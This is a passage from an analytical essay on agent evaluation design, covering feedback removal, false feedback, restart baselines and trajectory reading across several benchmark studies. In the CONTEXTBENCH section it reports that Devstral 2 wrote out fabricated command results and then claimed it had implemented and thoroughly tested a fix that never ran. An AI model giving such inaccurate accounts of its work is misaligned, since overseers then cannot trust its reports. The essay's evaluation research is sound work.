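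## Removing the environment or its feedback

An agent that has memorised a complete solution should perform almost as well when an evaluator removes the data, tools and scores. A small drop in performance is only weak evidence of recall, since a skilled agent can also do well without them. A large drop is more informative, but how to interpret it depends on what else changed when the environment was removed.

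### One completion against a coding session

Brilliantov and colleagues ran this experiment on 29 of the Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench. In the chat condition, the model has no tools. The harness sends it the task description and an automatic summary of the data, which includes a list of the files, the first lines of any text, and statistics such as the mean and range of each table column. The model replies with one complete program, which the harness runs. If the program crashes or writes an invalid submission, the harness returns the error and prompts the model for a corrected program, repeating this until it has a valid submission.

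In the other condition, the model works in a coding session, where it can open files, run code and try ideas on a small scale before it trains its final classifier. The paper calls this condition "Oneshot", but it isn't a one-shot attempt as defined here, because the model sees results throughout. The chat condition isn't strictly one either, because of the error messages. Both conditions allow six hours, and neither reveals scores on the hidden test data.

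GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 did far better in the coding session, and Gemma 4, a smaller model, also improved. Access to the environment made more difference than anything else Brilliantov and colleagues tried, including search algorithms and teams of agents.

A single completion scored much worse than the full agent, and the researchers treat this as evidence against memorisation. They argue that if the model had memorised the solutions, the two scores should be close, because recalling an answer takes no feedback. They conclude that the agent was solving the problems iteratively.

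### Other reasons for the gap

The comparison they cite for this conclusion sets the best of several coding sessions, within six hours in total, against a single chat completion, so some of the difference comes from having more attempts. Other results in the paper give an idea of how much. With GLM 5.2, a single session beat 55 per cent of human entries on average, and the best of as many independent sessions as fitted into 12 hours, chosen by the agent's own validation scores, beat 63 per cent. But extra attempts probably don't explain the whole gap, because the paper also compares single sessions with single completions and describes the improvement for GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 as dramatic.

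The error messages in the chat condition strengthen the argument in one way, because they let a model repair a remembered program that crashes. But the harness stops prompting the model once it has a valid submission, however poor. A program that reads the bat recordings at the wrong sampling rate may run without any error, and only a model in a coding session could open a few recordings and notice the mistake. Partial recall could therefore also produce a large gap between the two conditions.

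The data summary adds to this problem because it describes tables quite well but would contain little more than file names for 20,000 sound files. A remembered program may also be written for Kaggle's file layout, whereas MLE-bench builds its own test sets from Kaggle's labelled data.

The gap also depends on how well a model uses tools. The preview releases of DeepSeek V4 scored about the same in both conditions, while the final releases did clearly better in the coding session. According to Brilliantov and colleagues, the two versions have comparable base models, but the final one had much more training as a coding agent. A model's knowledge of Kaggle solutions comes largely from the text used to train its base model, so it probably changed much less than the gap did. (The later training could have included Kaggle tasks, which would complicate this.)

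The DeepSeek results also show why a small gap is poor evidence of recall. The environment hardly helped the preview releases, which by the memorisation argument would mean they were reciting solutions. But DeepSeek V4 Pro's preview earned a medal in only 20 per cent of its coding sessions, compared with 37 per cent for GLM 5.2, so it more likely gained little because it was bad at using the environment.

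So the gap is good evidence that GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 can't write complete, working solutions to most of these competitions. It is much weaker evidence that they worked out the main ideas themselves. It is also weaker evidence of iteration than the conclusion suggests, because the coding session's rules allow only one successful full training run. Much of the advantage must come from looking at the data and running small tests, rather than from revising a finished solution after seeing how it did.

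An intermediate condition, in which the model could open any file but couldn't run code, would help to separate these benefits. Its improvement over the chat condition would measure the value of seeing the data, and any further improvement from allowing code execution would measure the value of running programs.

### Withholding the verdict

A milder experiment keeps the environment and hides only the result of each submission. McFadyen and colleagues' test on Humanity's Last Exam was part of a larger study of this kind, which covered five benchmarks and six models (three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT). Each model attempted every task five times with feedback and five times without. On HealthBench, the feedback was the number of points earned instead of a right-or-wrong verdict. After each submission, with or without feedback, the harness prompted the model to refine its answer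 or try a different approach.

A run could include up to 999 submissions, but it ended early if the model used up its tokens or kept repeating itself. A second model checked for repetition by judging whether three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing. The table shows gains from the first submission to the highest level reached, in percentage points.

| | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Runs ending in repeated answers, without feedback | Runs ending in repeated answers, with feedback |
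|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 98.1% | 46.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 92.1% | 31.0% |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.5% | 21.0% |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 94.2% | 30.3% |

Feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Pro. HealthBench, TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) and FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) also showed larger gains with feedback, but those differences could be due to chance. The FrontierMath result is particularly uncertain because it is based on 12 public problems, some of which the newer models may have seen in training.

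On SWE-bench Pro, the models could run the project's code in both conditions, so hiding the verdict removed only a little of their information. On Humanity's Last Exam, the verdict was their only outside information. The small difference on SWE-bench Pro is therefore not good evidence that the models already knew the fixes. Feedback also helped newer models less than older ones on SWE-bench Pro, which might mean that newer models remember more of the fixes or that they are better at judging their own patches.

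The shares of runs that ended in repeated answers are hard to compare between conditions, because a correct answer ended a run only when there was feedback. The runs with feedback that never succeeded give a clearer figure: about 92 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam and 99 per cent on SWE-bench Pro ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer after the harness had rejected it. *Feedback Friction* (2025) similarly reports that models on reasoning tasks stopped improving below their theoretical ceiling, even with several rounds of high-quality feedback. A model may therefore gain little from feedback because it uses feedback badly, rather than because it already had the answer.

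The large gain on Humanity's Last Exam did not require a harness with access to the answers. The model gets the same message after every wrong submission, and the run counts as solved as soon as one submission is right. Sending "incorrect" after every submission would produce the same messages up to the first right answer, and so the same score, though the evaluator would still need the answers for scoring. The extra 16 points must therefore come from the models proposing further answers after being told the last one was wrong. Without that message, they mostly settled on one answer and repeated it until the run ended.

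Some of those further answers may come from better reasoning, but a model could also be trying several half-remembered answers. We can't tell which from the gain from feedback alone.

Models can also make up for missing feedback by criticising their own work. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026) let models revise their answers over up to 20 rounds. On two sets of programming problems, eight models averaged 66.4 per cent when they saw only their earlier answers, 73.4 per cent when they also got a model-written critique, and 75.0 per cent when the harness ran public tests on their programs. Replacing the test results with self-criticism would lower the average by only 1.6 points. The models got most of the tests' benefit by checking their own work, so the small drop is not evidence that they remembered the programs.

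Tu and colleagues also tested models with and without feedback on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems. Average accuracy was 74.1 per cent without feedback and 84.6 per cent when the models were told whether each answer was correct. Both conditions used about 107,000 tokens, so longer runs can't explain the difference. However, a model that is told its answer is correct can keep it, even if it was a lucky guess, so the gain may not come entirely from better reasoning.

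### False and irrelevant feedback

When an evaluator withholds feedback, the agent may behave differently simply because nothing comes back. Evaluators can avoid this by returning feedback that looks ordinary but is wrong. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt, the tools and the permitted actions the same and changed only what the tools returned. In their main experiments, an agent searches a collection of Wikipedia-like pages and gets the evidence it asked for, no evidence, or paragraphs from the wrong pages.

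The experiments used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page, and FEVER, where the agent checks whether the evidence supports a claim. They also included a small test on school-level arithmetic problems, using a calculator that could return misleading results.

| | True results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
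| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FEVER | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The HotpotQA scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, on a scale up to 100, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. In every case, scores were lower with misleading results than with no results.

GPT-4o's scores are the most relevant to recall. With no evidence at all, it reached 80 per cent of its normal score, so it evidently knew many of the answers already. But with irrelevant evidence its score fell almost to zero, which means it failed to give most of the answers it could have given from memory. An agent can therefore depend heavily on feedback even when it remembers the answer, so a sharp drop in score under false feedback doesn't show that it had nothing to recall.

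The agents may not have believed the false evidence, either. FEVER has three possible labels, so random guessing would get about a third of the claims right, and Qwen2.5-7B got 11 per cent. It may often have replied that it didn't have enough information, which would be sensible for an agent whose searches return the wrong pages. Llama-3.1-8B's score of 2.9 without evidence is also a doubtful measure of what it knows, since a smaller Qwen model scored 11.4 in the same condition. Llama may have handled the empty search results badly.

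The harm depended on how long the false evidence continued. When Zhang and colleagues misled Qwen2.5-7B early in a run and then let it retrieve true evidence, it scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, not far below its usual 44.8. When they gave it false evidence from pages on a related topic throughout the run, it scored 9.5. The tasks are short and the models fairly old, so these results may not apply to a current agent that spends hours on a program and can check a suspicious result in several ways.

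Tu and colleagues gave newer models false verdicts instead of false evidence, telling them either that every answer was incorrect or that every answer was correct. Performance fell by an average of 7.6 per cent on AIME 2025 and 2.6 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They call the models robust, which seems fair given how misleading the messages were. However, they report the best performance over 20 rounds, which hides any later decline.

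In the bat competition, an evaluator could show each agent a list of scores from somebody else's run. The agent would still make five submissions and receive five believable percentages, but the percentages would be unrelated to its programs. If its last submission were as good as it is with true scores, the scores probably don't guide its work. The evaluator would have to grade the last submission, because the best of the five could hide any decline caused by the false scores.

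Giving the agent false scores would be a good test of whether it uses its scores, but not of where its first program came from. False scores would also hurt an agent that was tuning a remembered program.

### Separating familiarity from the loop

To separate the effects of memorisation and iteration, an evaluator has to vary both. Suppose there are 50 competitions whose solutions were public when the model was trained and 50 new ones of similar difficulty. Two invented agents attempt every task twice, once in one shot and once with the full loop. The table gives the percentage they solve.

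| | Agent A, one shot | Agent A, full loop | Agent B, one shot | Agent B, full loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen tasks | 50 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Unseen tasks | 20 | 60 | 20 | 26 |

The agents perform identically on the seen tasks, where each gains 20 points from the feedback loop. An evaluator who tested only old competitions, as in the comparison of chat completions with coding sessions, would draw the same conclusion about both. On the unseen tasks, Agent A gains 40 points, so it can build a solution from feedback when it has none to remember. Agent B gains only 6, which suggests that on the old competitions it was mostly repairing programs it already knew.

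The difference between the two gains is called the interaction:

$$D = (S_{\text{loop}} - S_{\text{one}}) - (U_{\text{loop}} - U_{\text{one}})$$

$S$ is the score on seen tasks and $U$ is the score on unseen ones. For agent A, $D$ is 20 − 40 = −20 points, because the loop makes up for much of what the agent doesn't remember. For agent B, $D$ is 20 − 6 = +14 points, because the loop helps mainly when there is something to repair.

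The design also shows how much seen tasks inflate each agent's score. With the loop, agent A scores 10 points higher on seen tasks than on unseen ones, and agent B scores 44 points higher. Without the loop, the difference is 30 points for both. A one-shot test can therefore greatly overstate or understate how much familiarity raises an agent's final score.

Brilliantov and colleagues didn't run the chat condition on unseen tasks. Their nearest evidence is a comparison on NatureBench between Malena and MLEvolve, a harness that prompts the model for complete programs, runs them and builds on the results. With GLM 5.2, Malena beat the published result on 21.7 per cent of the tasks and MLEvolve on 10.8 per cent, so direct access to the environment may help even where there is little to remember. But this comparison can't replace the missing chat condition, because MLEvolve also iterates and because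 it typically checked its score half as often as Malena in a test that counted the best score.

### Ceilings and sample sizes

The interaction can be misleading when scores are close to 100 per cent. Suppose the loop raises an agent's score from 90 to 98 per cent on seen tasks and from 50 to 80 per cent on unseen ones. The gains are 8 and 30 points, so $D$ is −22, and the loop seems to matter much more on unseen tasks. But it could add at most 10 points on the seen tasks. Measured by the share of tasks it solved after the agent had failed them in one shot, the loop helped more on seen tasks (80 per cent) than on unseen ones (60 per cent).

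The same issue affects McFadyen and colleagues' results. With feedback, the models gained 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 16.0 on SWE-bench Pro, but their first submissions were right about 24 per cent of the time on the first benchmark and 53 per cent on the second. On both, resubmitting with feedback recovered about a third of the tasks they had first got wrong.

Neither scale is correct for every purpose, so it is safest to report all four scores and to choose tasks that leave room for improvement. The tasks can also be too hard. If an agent solves none of the unseen tasks with or without the loop, its gain of zero could mean either that it can't use feedback or that the tasks are beyond it.

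Estimating the interaction also takes a lot of data, because it combines the random errors of four scores. With 50 tasks in each group and one attempt per condition, the standard error of agent A's $D$ would be about 13 points if the four scores varied independently, so its value of −20 could easily be due to chance. The gap between the two agents on unseen tasks with the full loop is 34 points, with a standard error of about 9, so the same number of tasks would be enough to detect it. An evaluator who can do only a few runs, and mainly wants to know whether an agent can solve new problems, should use them on the unseen tasks.

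## One continuous run against independent restarts

An evaluator can test whether an agent learned from its earlier attempts or just had more of them by comparing one continuous run with a restart baseline, which is the best result from several independent runs that together use the same total budget.

In the bat competition, the evaluator could have five fresh copies of the agent make one submission each. Suppose each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 86 per cent. One submission would average 68 per cent, but the best of five would average 80. The original agent's climb from 62 to 81 would then be about what luck alone produces, even though three of its four later submissions set a new best.

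Researchers first made this comparison on short programs. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), Olausson, Inala and colleagues compared having models repair programs that had failed their tests with having them generate new ones using the same amount of compute. Repair often helped only modestly and sometimes not at all. RE-Bench (2024), a set of machine-learning research tasks from the evaluation group METR, included restarts in its scoring by dividing an agent's hours into several shorter runs and counting the best. WeirdML (2025), a set of unusual machine-learning problems, gives a model five submissions with feedback and records the highest score. As with the bat competition, a rise in score can't be attributed to feedback without a comparison with fresh attempts.

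### A smooth curve can come from luck

*EdgeBench*, which ByteDance's Seed team released in July 2026, extends the comparison to much longer runs. It has 134 tasks, from scientific data analysis and software engineering to formal proofs and games, and agents work on each for at least 12 hours. Human experts put an average of 57 hours into each task. The agent works in one container and submits to another, where a hidden grader returns feedback such as a score, a list of failed tests or a critique. The harness also grades the agent's files at fixed intervals without showing the agent the results. If the agent stops early, the harness resumes the run.

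Individual runs are uneven, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. But the best-so-far scores of all five models, averaged over the 134 tasks, closely follow one type of curve:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time spent on the task, $S_{\max}$ is the maximum score, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which the score reaches half that maximum, and $\beta$ controls how steeply the score rises. The researchers explain the curve's shape with a theory of learning in which each part of a task that the agent solves makes related parts easier, so progress is fastest when the agent has solved about half of what it can reach.

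The researchers also consider what curve luck would produce. On one pass-or-fail task, independent guessing produces an exponential curve, the continuous version of the repeated-attempt formula. A family of curves that includes this one fits their data slightly worse than the learning curve, with a typical error of 0.404 points instead of 0.390. They treat this as some evidence against luck, but accept that they can't tell from the fits alone which curve is right.

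I think the fits are even less informative than that, because the exponential curve describes luck on one task and the data average over many. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which lucky guesses solve a task, so the chance that the task is still unsolved at time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Suppose low rates are common and high rates are rare, with $\lambda$ following an exponential distribution across tasks. The average share solved is then

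$$1 - \int_0^\infty t_{\text{mid}}\, e^{-t_{\text{mid}}\lambda}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{t}{t + t_{\text{mid}}} = \frac{1}{1 + t_{\text{mid}}/t}$$

This is exactly the learning curve with $\beta = 1$. With a ceiling of 54.8 and a $t_{\text{mid}}$ of 48 minutes, it comes within 0.3 points of every average that *EdgeBench* lists for Claude Opus 4.8, from 39.0 after two hours to 51.3 after twelve. An agent that learned nothing could therefore have produced the same curve, though this doesn't mean Opus 4.8 was guessing.

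### Twelve hours in one piece or in six

The restart test is therefore much better evidence. The researchers ran Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks, with 12 hours per task in each of two conditions. In one, it worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six independent two-hour attempts, and only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1, so carrying experience forward added 6.9 points.

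The 6.9 points measure only the benefit of not restarting every two hours, because the agent could still submit work, read the grader's response and revise within each short attempt.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The continuous score averages three runs per task, but the restart score at 12 hours uses all six short attempts, so it has only one best-of-six result for each of the 17 tasks. Lucky or unlucky attempts on a few tasks could shift the average noticeably.

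The gain also depends on how the researchers divided the time budget. In every restart, the agent has to spend part of its two hours reading the task and building basic tools. Over the full benchmark, Opus 4.8 averaged 6.7 points more after four hours than after two, so three four-hour attempts might have been a stronger baseline than six two-hour ones. The fairest comparison would use the best of several splits, but the researchers tested only one.

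The continuous run keeps lessons, such as which approaches failed, but also working code and trained models that a restarted agent has to build again. Some of the 6.9 points may therefore come from avoiding repeated work rather than from learning.

Another experiment separates the effect of the agent's conversation history from that of its files. On 14 tasks, the harness repeatedly started a new session in the same workspace, and in each one the agent read a progress file containing notes and the grader's feedback. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with these restarts and 42.6 in a continuous session. GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 with restarts and 26.1 without. Results on individual tasks varied a lot in both directions, but on average the agents scored no lower without the earlier conversation as long as they kept their files and notes.

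On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000. But the gap was already 5.8 points after two hours, so the advantage can't come mainly from remembering the early part of a long run. To test whether an agent benefits from what it learned earlier or just from the code it had already written, an evaluator could restart it with its earlier notes but none of its earlier code.

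### When each restart is a single program

Restarts can be much shorter than two hours. *GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) compared iteration with sets of independent programs, each written in a single attempt. It tested eight models on ten prediction tasks using tabular data, with 480 runs in each condition. A score of 0 matches a trivial solution and 1 matches a reference solution. Runs without a valid final result score 0.

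| Condition | Average score | Model calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 0.536 | 1.0 | 2,400 |
| Best of four independent programs | 0.672 | 4.0 | 10,200 |
| Best of eight independent programs | 0.686 | 8.0 | 20,400 |
| Iteration without set stages | 0.527 | 6.1 | 19,900 |
| Iteration with set stages | 0.754 | 7.6 | 43,200 |

In the last condition, the agent chose the order of stages such as planning, inspecting the data, building a model and repairing code. Its total gain over a single program was 0.218. Eight independent programs achieved 0.150 of that, so roughly 70 per cent of the apparent benefit of iteration came from having more attempts. The remaining 0.068 had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.038 to 0.098.

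Tsymbalov and colleagues matched model calls but not tokens, and the iterating agent used about twice as many tokens. With equal tokens, the baseline would have had around 17 programs instead of eight. The extra programs probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since doubling the number from four to eight added only 0.014.

The differences between tasks matter much more. Iteration beat a single program by 0.903 on lattice-physics, where the agent predicts the results of nuclear fuel simulations, but by only 0.019 on a malware task. Iteration did worse than the eight independent programs on six of the ten tasks. It led them by 0.627 on lattice-physics, and without that task its average lead falls from 0.068 to 0.006. The published interval reflects variation between runs, but the result could easily have been different with another ten tasks.

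Lattice-physics is still an impressive case. A single program scored 0.080, the best of eight scored 0.356, and iteration scored 0.983, so repeated guessing evidently couldn't find what the iterating agent found. On most of the other tasks, a standard program was already good and there was little left to learn.

It is less clear that revision caused the gain. The independent programs came from a model with no separate step for inspecting the data. When Tsymbalov and colleagues removed that step from the iterating agent, its score fell to 0.670, slightly below that of the eight independent programs, even though it could still see validation scores, read error messages and revise its work. Some of the drop came from a larger share of invalid submissions, but much of the advantage over restarts seems to have depended on looking at the data. The iterating agent also received hints from hidden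 checks on its methods, which the restarts did not.

Iteration without set stages did worse than restarting, but for a different reason. Many runs broke the rules of the environment, so only 69 per cent ended validly. The runs that received a final score averaged 0.762, compared with 0.716 for the best of eight programs. The agent produced good models but often failed to submit them properly, so its low overall score is not evidence that it couldn't use feedback.

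The call budget also affected which method scored higher. After two calls, the best validation score so far averaged 0.164 for staged iteration and 0.594 for restarts, because the iterating agent was still planning and inspecting. After four calls, restarts still led by 0.655 to 0.639, so an evaluator who stopped there would have seen no advantage in iteration. After six calls, staged iteration led by 0.716 to 0.691.

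### Better solutions or better choices

Brilliantov and colleagues tested much longer attempts and found little benefit from passing work between sessions. They gave GLM 5.2 a 24-hour attempt at each of 29 Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench. Each attempt was divided into coding sessions of up to six hours, with one full training run per session. They compared four ways to begin a new session: starting from nothing, continuing from the latest solution, continuing from the solution with the best validation score, or following a rule that balanced promising solutions against less explored ones. A session that inherited a solution also received a written account of its design and results.

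None of the four strategies was significantly better than another. The largest difference was between the balancing rule and independent sessions, where the balancing rule scored 2.71 percentile points higher on the human leaderboard, with an interval from −1.44 to 6.60. Continuing from the latest solution beat starting afresh by only 0.51 points. The intervals are wide enough to be consistent with a modest benefit, but there is no sign of a large one.

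Malena, which works in one unbroken session, beat the independent sessions by 5.09 points, with an interval from 1.34 to 8.98. This appears to agree with the result from *EdgeBench*, but MLE-bench agents don't see their test scores, so they have to choose a final submission using their own validation scores. The table shows the average percentage of human entries beaten by the chosen submission and by the best one.

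| | Chosen submission | Best submission |
|---|---|---|
| One unbroken session | 69.3 | 71.2 |
| Independent sessions | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Continuing from the latest solution | 64.7 | 66.9 |
| Continuing from the best solution | 66.2 | 69.0 |
| Balancing rule | 66.9 | 70.9 |

The independent sessions produced solutions about as good as Malena's but were worse at identifying them, which accounts for almost all of Malena's 5.09-point lead. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that this is because one long session tests all its programs on the same held-out data, so their scores are comparable, while each independent session makes its own split. One of their experiments supports this explanation. Over 12 hours, giving the sessions a shared starting workspace cut the points lost to poor choices from 5.4 to 2.0, although it also made the best solutions worse.

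Choosing well helps somebody who needs one working program, but it is different from using earlier results to find a better solution, which restart tests are usually meant to measure. An evaluator can separate the two by reporting both the chosen result and the best one.

Better selection among submissions can't explain the 6.9-point gain on *EdgeBench*, because in both conditions the hidden grader scores every submission and the best one counts. The two studies' results therefore still conflict on how much an agent's experience from earlier attempts improves the solutions themselves.

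Feedback is one likely reason. Over 12 hours, an agent on *EdgeBench* learns from its scores what the hidden grader rewards, and a restart loses that knowledge. The Kaggle agents received no such scores, so they had less to lose by restarting. The length of the attempts also matters. On a similar set of Kaggle tasks, scores typically levelled off after 5 to 10 hours, so a six-hour session could achieve most of the available improvement. A two-hour attempt on a task built for 12 hours is more likely to end while the agent is still making progress.

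### When restarts win

McFadyen and colleagues found that restarting was better on average on all five of their main benchmarks. They reanalysed recorded runs to compare one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens. A task counted as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The last column gives the total budget at which ten runs overtook one.

| | One run | Ten shorter runs | Budget at which ten runs overtook one |
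|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million tokens |
| SWE-bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million tokens |

The large gains from restarting are on the two benchmarks where the model only answers questions. It has no files to keep and no environment to explore, so starting again loses little. On the other three benchmarks the model works with tools, and ten short runs did better than one long run only near the largest budget tested. With a smaller budget, each short run would have ended before making useful progress.

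This comparison also favours restarts in a way that the 12-hour one does not. Most unsuccessful runs in these experiments ended early because the model kept repeating its answer, so the single run was allowed the same budget but often left much of it unused. Ten fresh runs gave the model ten chances to start with a different idea. The harnesses for *EdgeBench* and Malena instead prompted the agent to keep working until time ran out.

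Restarting can therefore beat a continuous run because it helps a stuck model, even if the model uses feedback well until it gets stuck. An evaluator could check this by letting the stuck model use its remaining tokens and giving it a firmer instruction to change approach than the standing invitation in these runs.

Newer models gained less from restarts on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved fewer problems in ten short runs than in one long one, and Opus 4.6 did so on TerminalBench too. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. Still, the trend is what one would expect if newer models are better at making continued progress within a run, and it may help explain why Opus 4.8 benefited from a continuous run on *EdgeBench*.

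The four studies use the word "restart" for quite different things:

| | What one restart contains | How the best result is chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EdgeBench* | Two hours of work with graded submissions | Hidden grader's score | Continuous run ahead by 6.9 points |
| Tsymbalov and colleagues | One program written in one go | Score on validation data | Staged iteration ahead by 0.068, mostly from one task |
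| Brilliantov and colleagues | A coding session of up to six hours | Agent's own validation score | No significant benefit from inheriting a solution |
| McFadyen and colleagues | A run with a tenth of the tokens | Any success counts | Restarts ahead by 2.8 to 28.3 points |

In a six-hour coding session, the agent may already have done all the iteration it needed, so the lack of a significant benefit there doesn't mean feedback adds nothing.

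### Starting scores and shared memories

Restarting deletes the agent's files and conversation but not what it memorised in training, so a restart baseline can't rule out that the agent recalled its starting point.

Suppose the bat agent remembers the winning program with several faults. In each two-hour attempt, it starts from that program, repairs a few faults and scores 70 per cent. In a continuous run, it has time to repair them all and scores 81 per cent. The continuous run shows a gain of 11 points, and the agent did use its earlier results, but the main idea came from memory. If the agent remembers the program perfectly, every attempt scores 81 per cent and the gain is zero. The gain would also be zero if the agent remembered nothing but could work out the solution within two hours.

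*EdgeBench* tries to reduce the influence of prior knowledge by comparing models with similar starting points. It uses 18 tasks on which different models' first attempts scored about the same, around 7 points on average, and defines a model's learning speed as its improvement over two hours. Learning speed grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A trend fitted to the leading models shows it doubling roughly every three months.

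Newer models didn't consistently submit more often, but a larger share of their submissions set a new best score, so extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain the trend. However, the researchers ran the restart comparison only on Opus 4.8, so nobody knows how much of each model's two-hour improvement independent restarts would have matched.

Similar first scores also don't imply similar knowledge. A model that partly remembers a program may at first score as badly as one that remembers nothing. Once it gets error messages, it will improve much faster, so by this measure it will look like the faster learner. The problem is worse when all the first scores are very low, since there is little room for differences in knowledge to show.

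One *EdgeBench* task shows how memory and iteration can mix. The agent has to recreate the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave from the original detector data. Without internet access, GPT-5.5 raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0 over 12 hours. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved the best score by at least 0.1 points. The biggest jump came between the fourth and fifth hours. The grader's component scores had shown that the agent's account of the two merging black holes was weak, and the agent spent 17 submissions adjusting their masses and related settings.

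An agent restarted every two hours would have had to reach that step much sooner, so the continuous run probably helped. But GPT-5.5 had very likely seen the masses in training, since the 2016 paper announcing the discovery gives them. In its first submission, it may also have drawn on the many public accounts of how to process these data. A restart test on this task would measure how much the long search added to that knowledge, but not how much the agent knew at the start.

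Using tasks that the model can't have seen would help. Tsymbalov and colleagues included four competitions from after the models' training ended and two artificial datasets. On these six tasks, staged iteration beat the eight independent programs by an average of only 0.018, with gains on three tasks and losses on the other three. Six tasks are too few to show whether iteration is more or less valuable on unfamiliar tasks, especially since standard methods for tabular data also work on new datasets.

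Comparing the restarts' first submissions, as well as their final scores, can also provide some evidence about recall. Independent runs share only the task, the harness and the model. If five fresh agents all begin the bat task by discarding sound below 15 kilohertz, and nothing in the instructions or recordings suggests that number, they probably got it from training. If their first programs differ widely and only the continuous run finds the winning design, the model is much less likely to have memorised that design.

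## Reading the record of what the agent did

A trajectory shows the order in which things happened, which scores and finished programs don't. A reader can use it to check whether the agent had a solution before it had any information, and whether its results changed what it did next.

If the bat agent writes a complete program before it opens any recordings, that suggests recall, although an agent that knew only the standard recipe for sound classification could do the same. The suspicion is stronger if the program contains something that neither the task nor the environment supplied, such as the 15-kilohertz filter or the name of a file that Kaggle provided in 2021 but the benchmark doesn't include.

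A reader also looks at what the agent does after each test. If three tests fail in different ways and the agent submits its original program unchanged, the tests contributed nothing. A passing test is uninformative here because it gives the agent no reason to change anything. If the agent finds that its program confuses two species with similar pitch, adds call length as an input and then checks those two species again, it has used its results. That is good evidence of iteration, but the agent could be iterating on a remembered program.

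### 107 commands in one reply

*CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) is a set of 1,136 software tasks for which human experts marked the code that a programmer needs to read. The harness records which code each agent opens. The researchers noticed that Mistral AI's Devstral 2 often wrote out a whole debugging session in one reply, including the search for the bug, the fix, the tests and their results, without waiting for the harness to run anything.

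They print one such run, on a bug in Django's call_command function. Devstral 2 read the task and wrote nearly 14,000 tokens containing 107 commands, with remarks such as "Great! The tests pass." The harness accepts one command at a time, so it rejected the reply. Devstral 2 then wrote that it had implemented and thoroughly tested the fix, and submitted.

The researchers offer two explanations. Devstral 2 may have been trained on SWE-bench tasks or their fixes, which would let it write a confident solution from memory. Or it may have been trained on coding sessions with a different format, so that it used the wrong format for this harness and continued as if the replies had already arrived.

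The printed run gives little support to the first explanation, because a model can invent a debugging session for a bug it has never seen. Devstral 2 named a specific file as the one it had fixed, but its import line for call_command already points to that file. The exact lines of its fix would be much better evidence, but the published excerpt leaves them out.

The researchers also warn that memorisation can inflate scores, but it almost certainly didn't in this run. The token counts show that the long reply was the model's first, and none of its 107 commands ran, so even if Devstral 2 remembered the fix, its submission would have contained no changes. Across the benchmark, Devstral 2 averaged 22 steps of reading code per task, more than GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so most of its successes probably came from ordinary step-by-step runs.

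Another run in *CONTEXTBENCH* shows that an agent can ignore a result without having memorised the fix. Django ignored a time-zone setting when a project used several databases. The agent, GPT-5 in the OpenHands harness, couldn't run the MySQL database, so it reproduced the bug in SQLite, but then it fixed only the MySQL code because its first keyword search had led there. An agent that remembered the gold patch would have changed the SQLite and Oracle code too.

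### 224 submissions and 27 improvements

In the gravitational-wave run from *EdgeBench*, the agent's edits followed its results much more closely. GPT-5.5's score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, with 27 improvements of at least 0.1 points. Independent guesses would have produced only about six new bests in 224 submissions ($1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/224$), so the agent was clearly building on earlier work. But an agent that made small random changes to its best program and kept whatever helped could also set 27 new bests, so a reader has to look at the edits to rule that out.

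The grader scored five parts of the analysis: the signal's waveform at each of two detectors, a frequency plot for each, and the speed and separation of the merging black holes. Speed and separation together made up 30 per cent of the total score, and each waveform made up 15 per cent.

GPT-5.5 spent its first 11 submissions getting a stable program and replacing a noisy estimate of the signal's frequency, which added 4.5 points. It then split the problem of matching the waveforms into smaller searches, such as aligning the two detectors. Forty submissions of this kind raised the best score to 52.3. When broad changes to the signal processing stopped helping, it turned to the black holes' masses, as the component scores suggested. The score for the black holes' motion rose from 64.2 to 89.0, which added about 7.4 points to the overall score. In the final hours, it left the masses alone and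 corrected one detector's waveform, raising that waveform's score from roughly 47 to 95 and the overall score by about 7 more points.

In both stages, the agent was working on the component that improved. Random changes are unlikely to produce this pattern, so the run is good evidence that the agent used feedback to direct its search.

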